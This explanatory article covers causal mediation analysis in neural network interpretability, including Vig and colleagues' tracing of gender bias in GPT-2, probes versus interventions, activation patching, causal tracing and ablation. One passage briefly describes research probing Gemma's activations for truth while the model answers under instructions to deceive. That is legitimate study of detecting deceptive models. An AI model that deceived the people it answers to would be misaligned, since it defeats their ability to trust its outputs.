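# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks, and when a null effect means something

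## What does it mean to intervene on part of a neural network?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it for questions about people, such as how a medicine works. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text, to trace how gender bias passes through them. The method has since spread through interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises a survey of that field around it.

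Causal mediation analysis involves three variables. The treatment is the input that a researcher changes, the outcome is the output measure, and the mediator is the internal part (or intermediate text) through which the change may pass. To find out what the mediator contributes, the researcher sets it to a chosen value and recomputes everything after it. This is an intervention, unlike recording the value that the mediator takes on its own.

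### The drug and the aspirin

The standard example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, describes a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease directly or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

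A health authority that wants to know whether the drug helps patients, given how they currently use aspirin, needs the total effect. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headache needs the direct effect, because it wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer led patients to take aspirin. The indirect effect is what the drug achieves through the extra aspirin alone.

A causal graph represents such a situation with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Here, one arrow runs from drug to recovery, and a second path runs from drug to aspirin to recovery. An equation, often called a mechanism, determines each variable's value from the variables that point to it.

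Suppose a researcher has only patient records, and finds that patients who take aspirin recover less often than those who don't. This may be because severely ill patients have more pain, so they take more aspirin, and are also less likely to recover. Severity would then be a confounder, a common cause of the mediator (taking aspirin) and the outcome (recovery), and aspirin would look harmful in the records even if it had no effect.

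Observing M = m means selecting the cases in which M had the value m, along with whatever caused it to have that value. Intervening means setting M to m in every case, regardless of its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(M = m), using what is known as the do-operator. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation as replacing the equation for M with the constant m, which removes all arrows into M and leaves every other equation unchanged. A randomised trial does this physically, because a coin toss rather than the patient's condition determines who gets the aspirin.

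*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses a very small model in which observing a variable and intervening on it give different results. Let a common cause U equal 1 with probability p, let M and Y both copy U, and let there be no arrow between M and Y. Whenever M = 1 is observed, Y is also 1, so P(Y = 1 | M = 1) = 1. Forcing M to 1 does not change U, and Y still copies U, so P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) = p. If p = 0.3, M and Y are perfectly associated in observed data, but forcing M to 1 leaves Y equal to 1 at its usual rate of 30 percent.

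### A network is a causal graph with known equations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers before it, using a formula whose coefficients (the weights) were set in training. The activation of a part of the network is the value or vector it computes on a given input. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, observed that such a network is already a causal model, with arrows from each layer to the layer above. The program contains the causal graph and all its equations, so a researcher doesn't have to argue for the graph the way an epidemiologist does.

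In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note that researchers can measure and manipulate the small parts of a neural network with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. The intervention do(M = m) means stopping the calculation at the chosen activation, overwriting it with m, and letting the remaining steps run.

Observing a network's activations can still mislead us about what causes what, even though we know the network's equations. The input is a common cause of every activation, so many activations vary together whether or not they influence one another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Suppose the activations h at some layer accurately predict y, whether a chat model will refuse a request. This is a fact about p(y | h), and it could hold even if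 h has no effect on refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both. To test whether h affects refusal, a researcher needs to estimate p(y | do(h = h̃)), the probability of refusal when they replace h with another value h̃. The result supports a claim only about the prompts and replacement values they tried.

Interventions on networks also avoid a limit of every clinical trial. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody ever sees the other outcome for that same patient. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial gets around it by comparing the averages of two randomised groups, which is enough to estimate a total effect. To measure the direct effect, however, one must give each patient the drug while holding aspirin at the level that patient would have taken without the drug, and the only sure way to learn this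 level is to observe the same patient untreated. Pearl, following the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, points out that no experiment with two separate groups can supply it, however well randomised. Medical studies of mediation therefore rely on further assumptions about the absence of confounding.

Vig and colleagues note that a researcher can produce a network's output for the same sentence under any intervention. The weights stay the same between runs and the first run doesn't affect the second, so researchers can observe the outcome both with and without the intervention for every input. They still average over many inputs, but to summarise the effects rather than to make up for outcomes they couldn't observe.

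### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. Write M(x) for the value that the mediator takes when the input is x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome when the input is x and the researcher forces the mediator to m. An ordinary run on x then gives Y(x, M(x)). The three effects compare other runs with this one:

- Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
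- Indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

To measure the total effect, the researcher changes the input and lets everything downstream respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original input and sets the mediator to the value it would have had under the changed input. In the aspirin case, measuring the indirect effect means withholding the drug and giving the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken because of the drug.

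In a simple example, a network has one input x, one mediator m = 2x, and an output y = x + 3m, so x affects y both directly and through m. The input then changes from 1 to 2.

| Run | Input | Mediator | Output | Difference from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 7 | |
| Input changed, mediator responds | 2 | 4 | 14 | 7 (total effect) |
| Input changed, mediator held at its original value | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 (direct effect) |
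| Input kept, mediator taken from the changed run | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 (indirect effect) |

The last two rows describe runs that occur only when someone writes a value into the calculation by hand, because no single input gives this network a direct path of 2 with a mediator of 2, or a direct path of 1 with a mediator of 4. Six sevenths of the effect passes through the mediator.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the equations are linear. In a nonlinear network they may not, because there can also be interaction, a part of the effect that depends on the mediator and the rest of the network changing together. Pearl proved that in every model, the total effect of going from x to x′ equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going from x′ back to x. In the tiny network, going back from 2 to 1 with the mediator held at 4 lowers the output from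 14 to 13, a direct effect of −1. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 6 gives the total effect, 6 − (−1) = 7.

Pearl calls the effects defined above "natural" because the mediator takes a value it would have had anyway under one of the two inputs. Robins and Greenland had defined the same direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). A "controlled" direct effect holds the mediator at a level the researcher chooses. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and whom the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding a variable constant cannot block the direct path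 from input to output.

Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" more loosely, for the change in output after setting the mediator to any alternative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. Pearl's definition requires the value that the mediator takes on the changed input. The two definitions can give quite different numbers for the same part of a network.

### The parts of a transformer

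Nearly all the experiments in this literature are on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

The vector at each token's position is known as the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. Each component of the layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

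stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components have added by that point.

Attention heads move information between positions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head weights the streams at the current and all earlier positions and writes the result into the current stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. "Neuron" usually means a single number in the output vector of a layer or of a component within it. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits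 into probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually compute the outcome from these logits or probabilities.

All of these parts can serve as mediators, and so can a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. The smallest standard version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Vig and colleagues studied, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and the largest has 1,200 (48 layers of 25).

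The residual stream supplies the direct path in mediation analysis. If a researcher overwrites the output of one head, the stream still carries everything else around that head to later layers. If the researcher instead overwrites the entire stream at every position after some layer, no path around it remains. The indirect effect then equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero, whatever the network has learned, so the choice of mediator partly determines the result.

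### Decodable information and used information

Before interventions became common, researchers usually studied activations with probes. A linear probe is a formula, w·a + b, that a researcher fits to predict some property, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement, from an activation a. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the property is decodable from that activation, but this doesn't show that the network uses the property.

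The tiny network shows why this does not follow. If we change its output equation from y = x + 3m to y = x and keep m = 2x, the probe x = m/2 still recovers the input exactly. The mediator also predicts the output perfectly, because the input causes both, just as U did above. Yet writing a new value into m has no effect on y, because the arrow from m to y is gone. In real networks, a probe can succeed for other reasons too. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) mentions that the probe may be powerful enough to compute the property itself, or that the property may already have been easy to read from the input.

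Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same separation in a trained model. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count the squares and rectangles in simple pictures until it made no errors. They then fitted probes for the count at each layer. They also copied activations from a run on one picture into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the patches containing objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations between a two-object and a one-object picture no longer changed the answer. This fits the architecture, because the model computes its answer from a separate summary token, and by the final layers information has little opportunity left to reach that token from the patches.

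In the middle layers, Huang and Chang found the reverse. Probes recovered the count poorly from the object patches, but copying the patch of a square from the two-object run onto the same square in the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a weak probe result doesn't prove irrelevance either. These patterns held across 20 pairs of pictures, all tested on one small model with an artificial task.

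The gap also appears in language models, though less starkly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads truth from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model answers "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the activations into some 16,000 features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for this purpose, and removed different groups of features. Removing features that had a lot of weight in the probe and also influenced the model's answer changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Over five repetitions, the averages were closer together, at 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 percent. The features with the most weight in the probe therefore seem to be a poor guide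 to what drives the answer, but the results don't show that they have no effect.

A probe can also mislead in the other direction, when researchers use it to choose where to intervene. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people to activations in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Ordinary least squares gave the best fit. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's, to test whether the model's predicted decade would move towards the second person's. It did not, and the mean squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

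The model does use birth year at this layer, although the result from the least-squares probe alone might have suggested otherwise. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe with a penalty on large weights, they obtained a different direction in the same activations, and swapping values along that direction cut the error to 7.1. People hardly differ along the least-squares direction, which has a variance of 0.02 against 3.83 for the other, so exchanging one person's value for another's changed the activation very little.

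## How did Vig and colleagues trace gender bias through GPT-2?

Language models absorb stereotypes from their training text, such as the assumption that nurses are women. Researchers can see this in a model's output, and a probe may find gender in its activations, but neither method identifies which parts of the network carry gender from input to output. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to look for those parts in GPT-2. Their 2020 study popularised an approach that began in 2017 and 2018, when, as Mueller and colleagues recount, researchers started forcing individual neurons on or off. The study contributed a method for scoring the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

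### The outcome measure and a worked example

After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" a probability of 3.1 percent. Vig and colleagues took as their outcome the ratio between the pronoun that goes against the stereotype and the one that fits it:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

For the nurse, the ratio is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A ratio below 1 means the model gives the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability, and a ratio of 1 means it gives both pronouns the same probability. For a doctor, stereotypically a man, the ratio is p(she)/p(he).

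The treatment replaces the profession with a noun of the opposite gender to its stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". After "The man said that", the model gives "he" 31.5 percent and "she" 2.4 percent, and the ratio rises to about 13.1. The ratio varies a great deal from sentence to sentence, so Vig and colleagues divided each change by the original ratio:

Total effect = (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

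Vig and colleagues scaled the direct and indirect effects in the same way, dividing each difference by the ratio for the original sentence. They then averaged each effect over all the sentences.

A model can have a large total effect without a large bias. For example, a model might give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but prefer "he" by 13.1 to 1 after "man". Its total effect would be 12.1, even though it has no stereotype about nurses. The measure mixes the stereotype with the model's ordinary knowledge that "he" goes with "man". A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published a shorter version of the study, complained that the paper neither defined bias nor linked the treatment effect to it.

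### Writing in values from the changed sentence

To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, Vig and colleagues ran GPT-2 on "The man said that" and recorded the neuron's value at the word "man". They then ran it on "The nurse said that", replaced the same neuron's value at the word "nurse" with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the ratio moved from 0.14 towards 13.1, some of the effect of changing the word passed through that neuron. To measure the direct effect, they ran the network on the "man" sentence but held the neuron at its value from the "nurse" sentence. They measured both effects for single neurons and for groups of neurons.

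To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences whose continuation depends on whom a pronoun refers to, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A natural continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", where the probability of a phrase is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The treatment changes "she" to "he".

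The mediator here is a head's attention weights, which determine what share it draws from each word of the sentence. Vig and colleagues took the head's weights for the final word "he" in the changed sentence and used them for the final word "she" in the original. This changes how much the head draws from "nurse" and "farmer" without changing the words themselves.

In both experiments, the replacement value comes from a run on the changed input, but later studies often use values from other sources. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classifies activation patching in general as a variant of causal mediation analysis.

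### The sentences

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] cried because", with 169 professions, giving 2,873 combinations. They kept only professions that are a single token in GPT-2. They used crowdsourced ratings to classify 130 of these as male, 29 as female and 10 as neutral. A few, such as "actress" and "policeman", have a gender by definition, and the researchers excluded these when calculating total effects.

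They also checked that gender affected the model's choice of pronoun in every template, by filling each one with "man" and "woman". With "man", the model gave "he" between 3.0 and 55.4 times the probability of "she", depending on the template, and with "woman", it gave "she" between 2.5 and 45.1 times the probability of "he".

Vig and colleagues took the sentences for their attention experiments from Winobias and Winogender, two tests of gender bias in resolving pronouns. They took 160 sentences from the Winobias development set, 130 from its test set, and 44 from Winogender. For most of their results, they removed every sentence with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development sentences.

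Filtering makes sense for mediation analysis, because there is little point in tracing an effect through the network if changing the input had no effect. But it also inflates the average total effect. On Winobias, the average for GPT-2 small is 0.249 with the filter and 0.115 without it. For a smaller "distilled" version of the model, it is 0.118 with the filter and 0.012 without it.

### Two input changes of very different strength

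The table gives the average total effects for five trained versions of GPT-2, and for a version of GPT-2 small with random weights.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Distilled | 82 | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Small | 117 | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 345 | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
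| Large | 774 | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| XL | 1,558 | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The random network has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and received the same sentences, but its total effect on the professions data was 0.12, compared with 112.28 for GPT-2 small. The effect therefore comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off, which Vig and colleagues attribute to larger models reproducing their training text, including its biases, more accurately. The professions data show no such trend, although the figure for XL is high.

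Replacing a profession with a gendered noun changed the output far more than swapping a pronoun did. In GPT-2 small, it multiplied the ratio by 113 on average, whereas swapping "she" for "he" multiplied it by 1.25 on Winobias and 1.10 on Winogender. Vig and colleagues suggest that the professions sentences contain a more explicit source of bias, in the representation of a single word. The word "man" almost determines the next pronoun. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, swapping the pronoun changes the output only if the model connects "she" with one of the two people and then connects that person with caring or screaming.

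The outcomes differ too. The professions data uses a ratio between pronouns and Winobias uses a ratio between phrases, so their total effects are not on the same scale. An indirect effect of 0.1 would be a large part of the total on Winobias but a negligible part on the professions data. Interpreting an indirect effect therefore requires knowing how much the input change moved the output overall.

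Vig and colleagues compared the effects with outside evidence about stereotypes. On the professions data, the logarithm of the total effect correlated with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, at 0.35 to 0.45. On the pronoun sentences, the correlation with employment statistics was weaker, at 0.17 to 0.26.

They also report a much larger effect for female-stereotyped professions than for male-stereotyped ones, 129.36 against 15.16 in GPT-2 small, and interpret this as a sign that society views women's professions more narrowly. These numbers do not fit the list of professions. The overall average of 112.28 is possible only if about 85 percent of the sentences belong to the group with the larger effect, but over three quarters of the professions on the list are male-stereotyped. The two labels in the published table may be swapped, which would reverse the conclusion.

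### A few heads and neurons are enough

In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. Vig and colleagues then asked how many heads they had to change together to match the effect of changing all 144. Testing every possible group would take far too long, so they used two approximate methods. One ranks heads by their individual effects and takes the top k. The other, a greedy search, repeatedly adds whichever head increases the joint effect most.

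Ten heads were enough, and the first six the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Results were similar for other versions of GPT-2, where 6 to 8 percent of heads were enough on Winobias and 4 to 5 percent on Winogender. In the random network, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

The three heads with the largest effects seem to have different functions. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, head 10 of layer 5 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 of the same layer attends to the words just after that person, and head 6 of layer 4 attends to the other person. An earlier study had linked head 10 of layer 5 to pronoun resolution based on its attention patterns.

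Replacing about 4 percent of the neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them, and 57 percent of those neurons were in the embedding (the token's vector before the first layer) or in the first layer. The set-up guaranteed that a small share of neurons would be enough, though it guaranteed nothing similar for attention heads. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must reproduce the total effect. The embedding holds 768 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in GPT-2 small, so about 8 percent was certain to be enough, and the experiment reduced this to 4 percent.

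Vig and colleagues found that many heads and neurons reduce the effect when added to the group, so a few components can match the effect of all of them together partly because others cancel out. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful search on the same professions sentences. In GPT-2 small, they found a set of at most 15 percent of the MLP neurons with a joint effect of about 8,655, about 77 times the total effect. Replacing everything evidently does not give the largest effect, because some neurons raise the ratio and others lower it.

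The location of the important heads also depends on the experiment. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used an enlarged set of professions sentences to search for these heads in GPT-2 small, and found most of them in the last four layers instead of the middle ones. They suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference. The method may also contribute, because they replaced the heads' outputs at the last word, whereas Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights.

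A reviewer had asked whether such findings could help anyone build a better model, and Chintam and colleagues offer some evidence that they can. They used text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns to retrain only the ten heads identified by mediation analysis. This improved the model's score on CrowS-Pairs, a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, by 3.5 percent, while retraining ten random heads did not improve it. On Winobias, the improvement was only 1.4 percent and not statistically significant.

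### How the effects combine

Vig and colleagues compared the effect of changing all the attention heads at once with the sum of the effects of changing each head alone. On WinoBias, the two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 percent, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work largely independently. Yan and colleagues later found pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects, so the conclusion holds better for the whole set of heads than for every pair.

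For neurons the results were completely different:

| | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual indirect effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Indirect effect of all neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as "synergistic", meaning they amplify one another. Part of this synergy may come from measuring the outcome as a ratio. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so separate additions to the logits multiply the ratio. Suppose two neurons each triple the ratio. Each has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 on its own, but together they multiply the ratio by nine, an effect of 8, even though neither influences the other.

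Many small effects that sum to 4.0, as in GPT-2 small, would compound in this way to roughly e⁴ − 1, or 54, about half of the observed 112.3. The same calculation for XL gives 17, but the observed value is 225.2, so compounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Compounding would also matter much less for heads, because their effects are small. For example, two increases of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent, barely more than their sum.

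Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect of swapping the pronoun was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for each of the ten most important heads and for all heads together. This surprised them because GPT-2 is nonlinear. The effects nearly added up because a head's new attention weights changed the ratio by about the same amount whether the sentence contained "she" or "he", so there was little interaction between the weights and the pronoun. When they plotted these two amounts against each other for every head and sentence, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, though with considerable scatter (R² = 0.78). Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that an indirect effect may still contain interactions with other components.

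In every version of GPT-2 except the distilled one, the attention heads' joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the effect of swapping the pronoun passed through the heads. The rest took other routes; for example, "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions. When the mediator is all the neurons, the equation holds trivially because no direct path is left.

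### Limits of the study

The largest model in the study has about 1.6 billion parameters. Later studies of other models disagree about where gender bias lies, so the middle layers of GPT-2 are not a general answer. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) reports that gender bias in Meta's LLaMA models is most prominent in the MLPs of early and later layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) tests the heads of Llama-7B by intervention and finds the most important ones spread over all layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews several more studies, most of which place biased heads and neurons near the end of the network. These studies use different sentences and scores as well as different models, so their disagreement doesn't show that any one of them is wrong.

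Vig and colleagues also tested five other models. For attention heads, Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, gave broadly similar results to GPT-2. BERT and two related models, which fill in missing words, gave mixed results. These models have no single obvious way to score a phrase of several tokens, and in the large version of BERT the indirect effects looked concentrated under one scoring method and spread out under another. None of the five models showed the sharp peak in the embedding layer found for GPT-2's neurons.

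Changing the outcome measure made less difference. When Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other measures, including the difference between normalised probabilities, larger models still tended to show larger effects. The effects were less concentrated in absolute terms, but the same components stood out.

One NeurIPS reviewer also noted that the templates vary only the noun, although verbs such as "cried" and "drove" may have gender associations too. Another doubted that the method would extend to treatments with more than two values, such as which of 20 topics a text is about. That reviewer also wanted the paper to state the assumption that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome, and worried that residual connections might violate it. The objection about confounding applies to studies that infer mediation from observed data, but not to one in which the researchers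 set the mediator themselves.

The study also treats gender as binary. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge this in the NeurIPS version of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, along with the restriction to English and to a small set of constructed sentences. They also ran a neutral version of the experiment, in which they replaced the profession with "person" and compared "they" with "he" or "she". The total effects were much smaller, at 7.5 in GPT-2 small and 9.6 in medium, and were spread across the layers instead of concentrated in the embedding. Vig and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The result is inconclusive, because in a sentence such as "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may refer to a group of other people.

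## What do later methods put in place of the original activation?

Vig and colleagues replaced the original activation with one from a run on a changed sentence. Later researchers have also used zeros, averages, activations from noisy inputs, and edited copies of the original activation. The choice determines how much the mediator changes and what the experiment tests.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

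The later method most similar to the 2020 one is activation patching between two matched prompts, also called an interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should continue with "Paris". Let the first be the original prompt and the second the changed one, and let the outcome be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

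Noising puts a changed activation into the original run:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activation of interest, such as the output of one MLP.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run, and measure how far the outcome has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Denoising puts an original activation into the changed run:

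1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save the activation.
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", but overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the outcome has moved back towards "Rome".

Noising measures Pearl's indirect effect. Denoising measures Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′)), the indirect effect of going from x′ back to x. Researchers often divide either result by the gap between the two ordinary runs. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the Colosseum and −4 for the Louvre, a gap of 8. If denoising an MLP raises the logit difference from −4 to 2, it restores 75 percent of the gap. Noising the same MLP might lower the logit difference only from 4 to 2, which is 25 percent of the gap. The two percentages would be equal in a linear network, but interaction can make them differ.

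Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between noising and denoising. Suppose a component C responds only if A and B both have their original values. Noising A alone then breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B still has its changed value. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone does not break the behaviour, and denoising A alone restores it. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

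Patching in either direction sets the mediator to a value that the network computes for a real sentence. The mediator changes only to the extent that the two prompts differ, so anything they share is preserved, including the language and the fact that the sentence is about a landmark's location. Patching with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the language of the prompt. Mueller and colleagues describe such interventions as precise but low in recall, since they miss every component that does not respond to the chosen contrast.

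Matched inputs are still common. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during chatbot training, uses noising by default. Its two inputs come from the better and worse answers to a question.

### Causal tracing with noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that needs no second prompt, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find out where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, they ran it on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activations. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

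Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent over 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly without noise. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

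The noise in these experiments had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. When the two standard deviations were equal, the total effect became very small and Meng and colleagues could hardly measure indirect effects, because restoration can recover only what the noise has destroyed. If the noise lowered the probability from 27 to 26 percent, restoring even an activation with all the information about the subject could raise it by only about one point. Dividing by the total effect does not help, because a denominator close to zero magnifies random fluctuations. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than that of Meng and colleagues can leave the model able to find the right answer without restoration.

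They also wrote in 2024 that few researchers still used noise, but it still appears in later work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing, with noise of three standard deviations, to models that generate text by filling in masked words. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses three standard deviations, for models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and measures the outcome as a logit difference instead of a probability.

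### Noise or different words, probability or logits

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested how much such choices matter in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". When they repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLPs was two to five times higher with noise, and with swapped words the peak hardly stood out. The reverse held for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, where swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

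The two methods also identified different attention heads. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task, including "name movers", which copy a name to the output. On ordinary sentences, the name movers gave 58 percent of their attention to "Mary". After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", that share fell to 26 percent, and 21 percent went to "John". The noise had apparently disrupted how the heads normally work as well as removing information. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference when a name had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added.

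The results also depended on the outcome measure. Some heads lower the score of the correct name, and these harmful heads can be hard to detect using probability. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" had already reduced the probability of the correct answer to 3 percent, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most three percentage points. Only one of the two known harmful heads was detected using probability, while both were detected using logit difference. The measure also affected where factual recall seemed to happen. With replaced words, the total MLP effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

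The results also depended on how many layers were restored at once and which words were changed. Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects, so results for a group of layers do not apply to any one of them. In the John and Mary task, changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, but changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under most combinations of method and measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, measuring logit differences, and trying single layers first. They tested only denoising, in models of up to six billion parameters.

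### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation tests more broadly whether the model needs the information in a component at all. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other input. Some researchers draw that input at random. Others use a matched prompt, which makes resample ablation the same as noising.

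To compare how far each method moves a mediator, suppose a neuron takes values between 8 and 12 on sentences about landmarks, with an average of 10. Its value is 11 for the Colosseum and 9 for the Louvre.

| Intervention on the Colosseum run | Value written | Distance from the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the Louvre run | 9 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, random landmark | 8 to 12 | 0 to 3 |
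| Zero ablation | 0 | 11 |

Zero ablation sets this neuron to a value it never takes on such sentences, but it would barely change a neuron that is usually close to zero. Mean ablation does not change a neuron whose value is already average. Averages and resampled values preserve whatever is constant across the reference inputs, so the choice of these inputs affects what the intervention removes.

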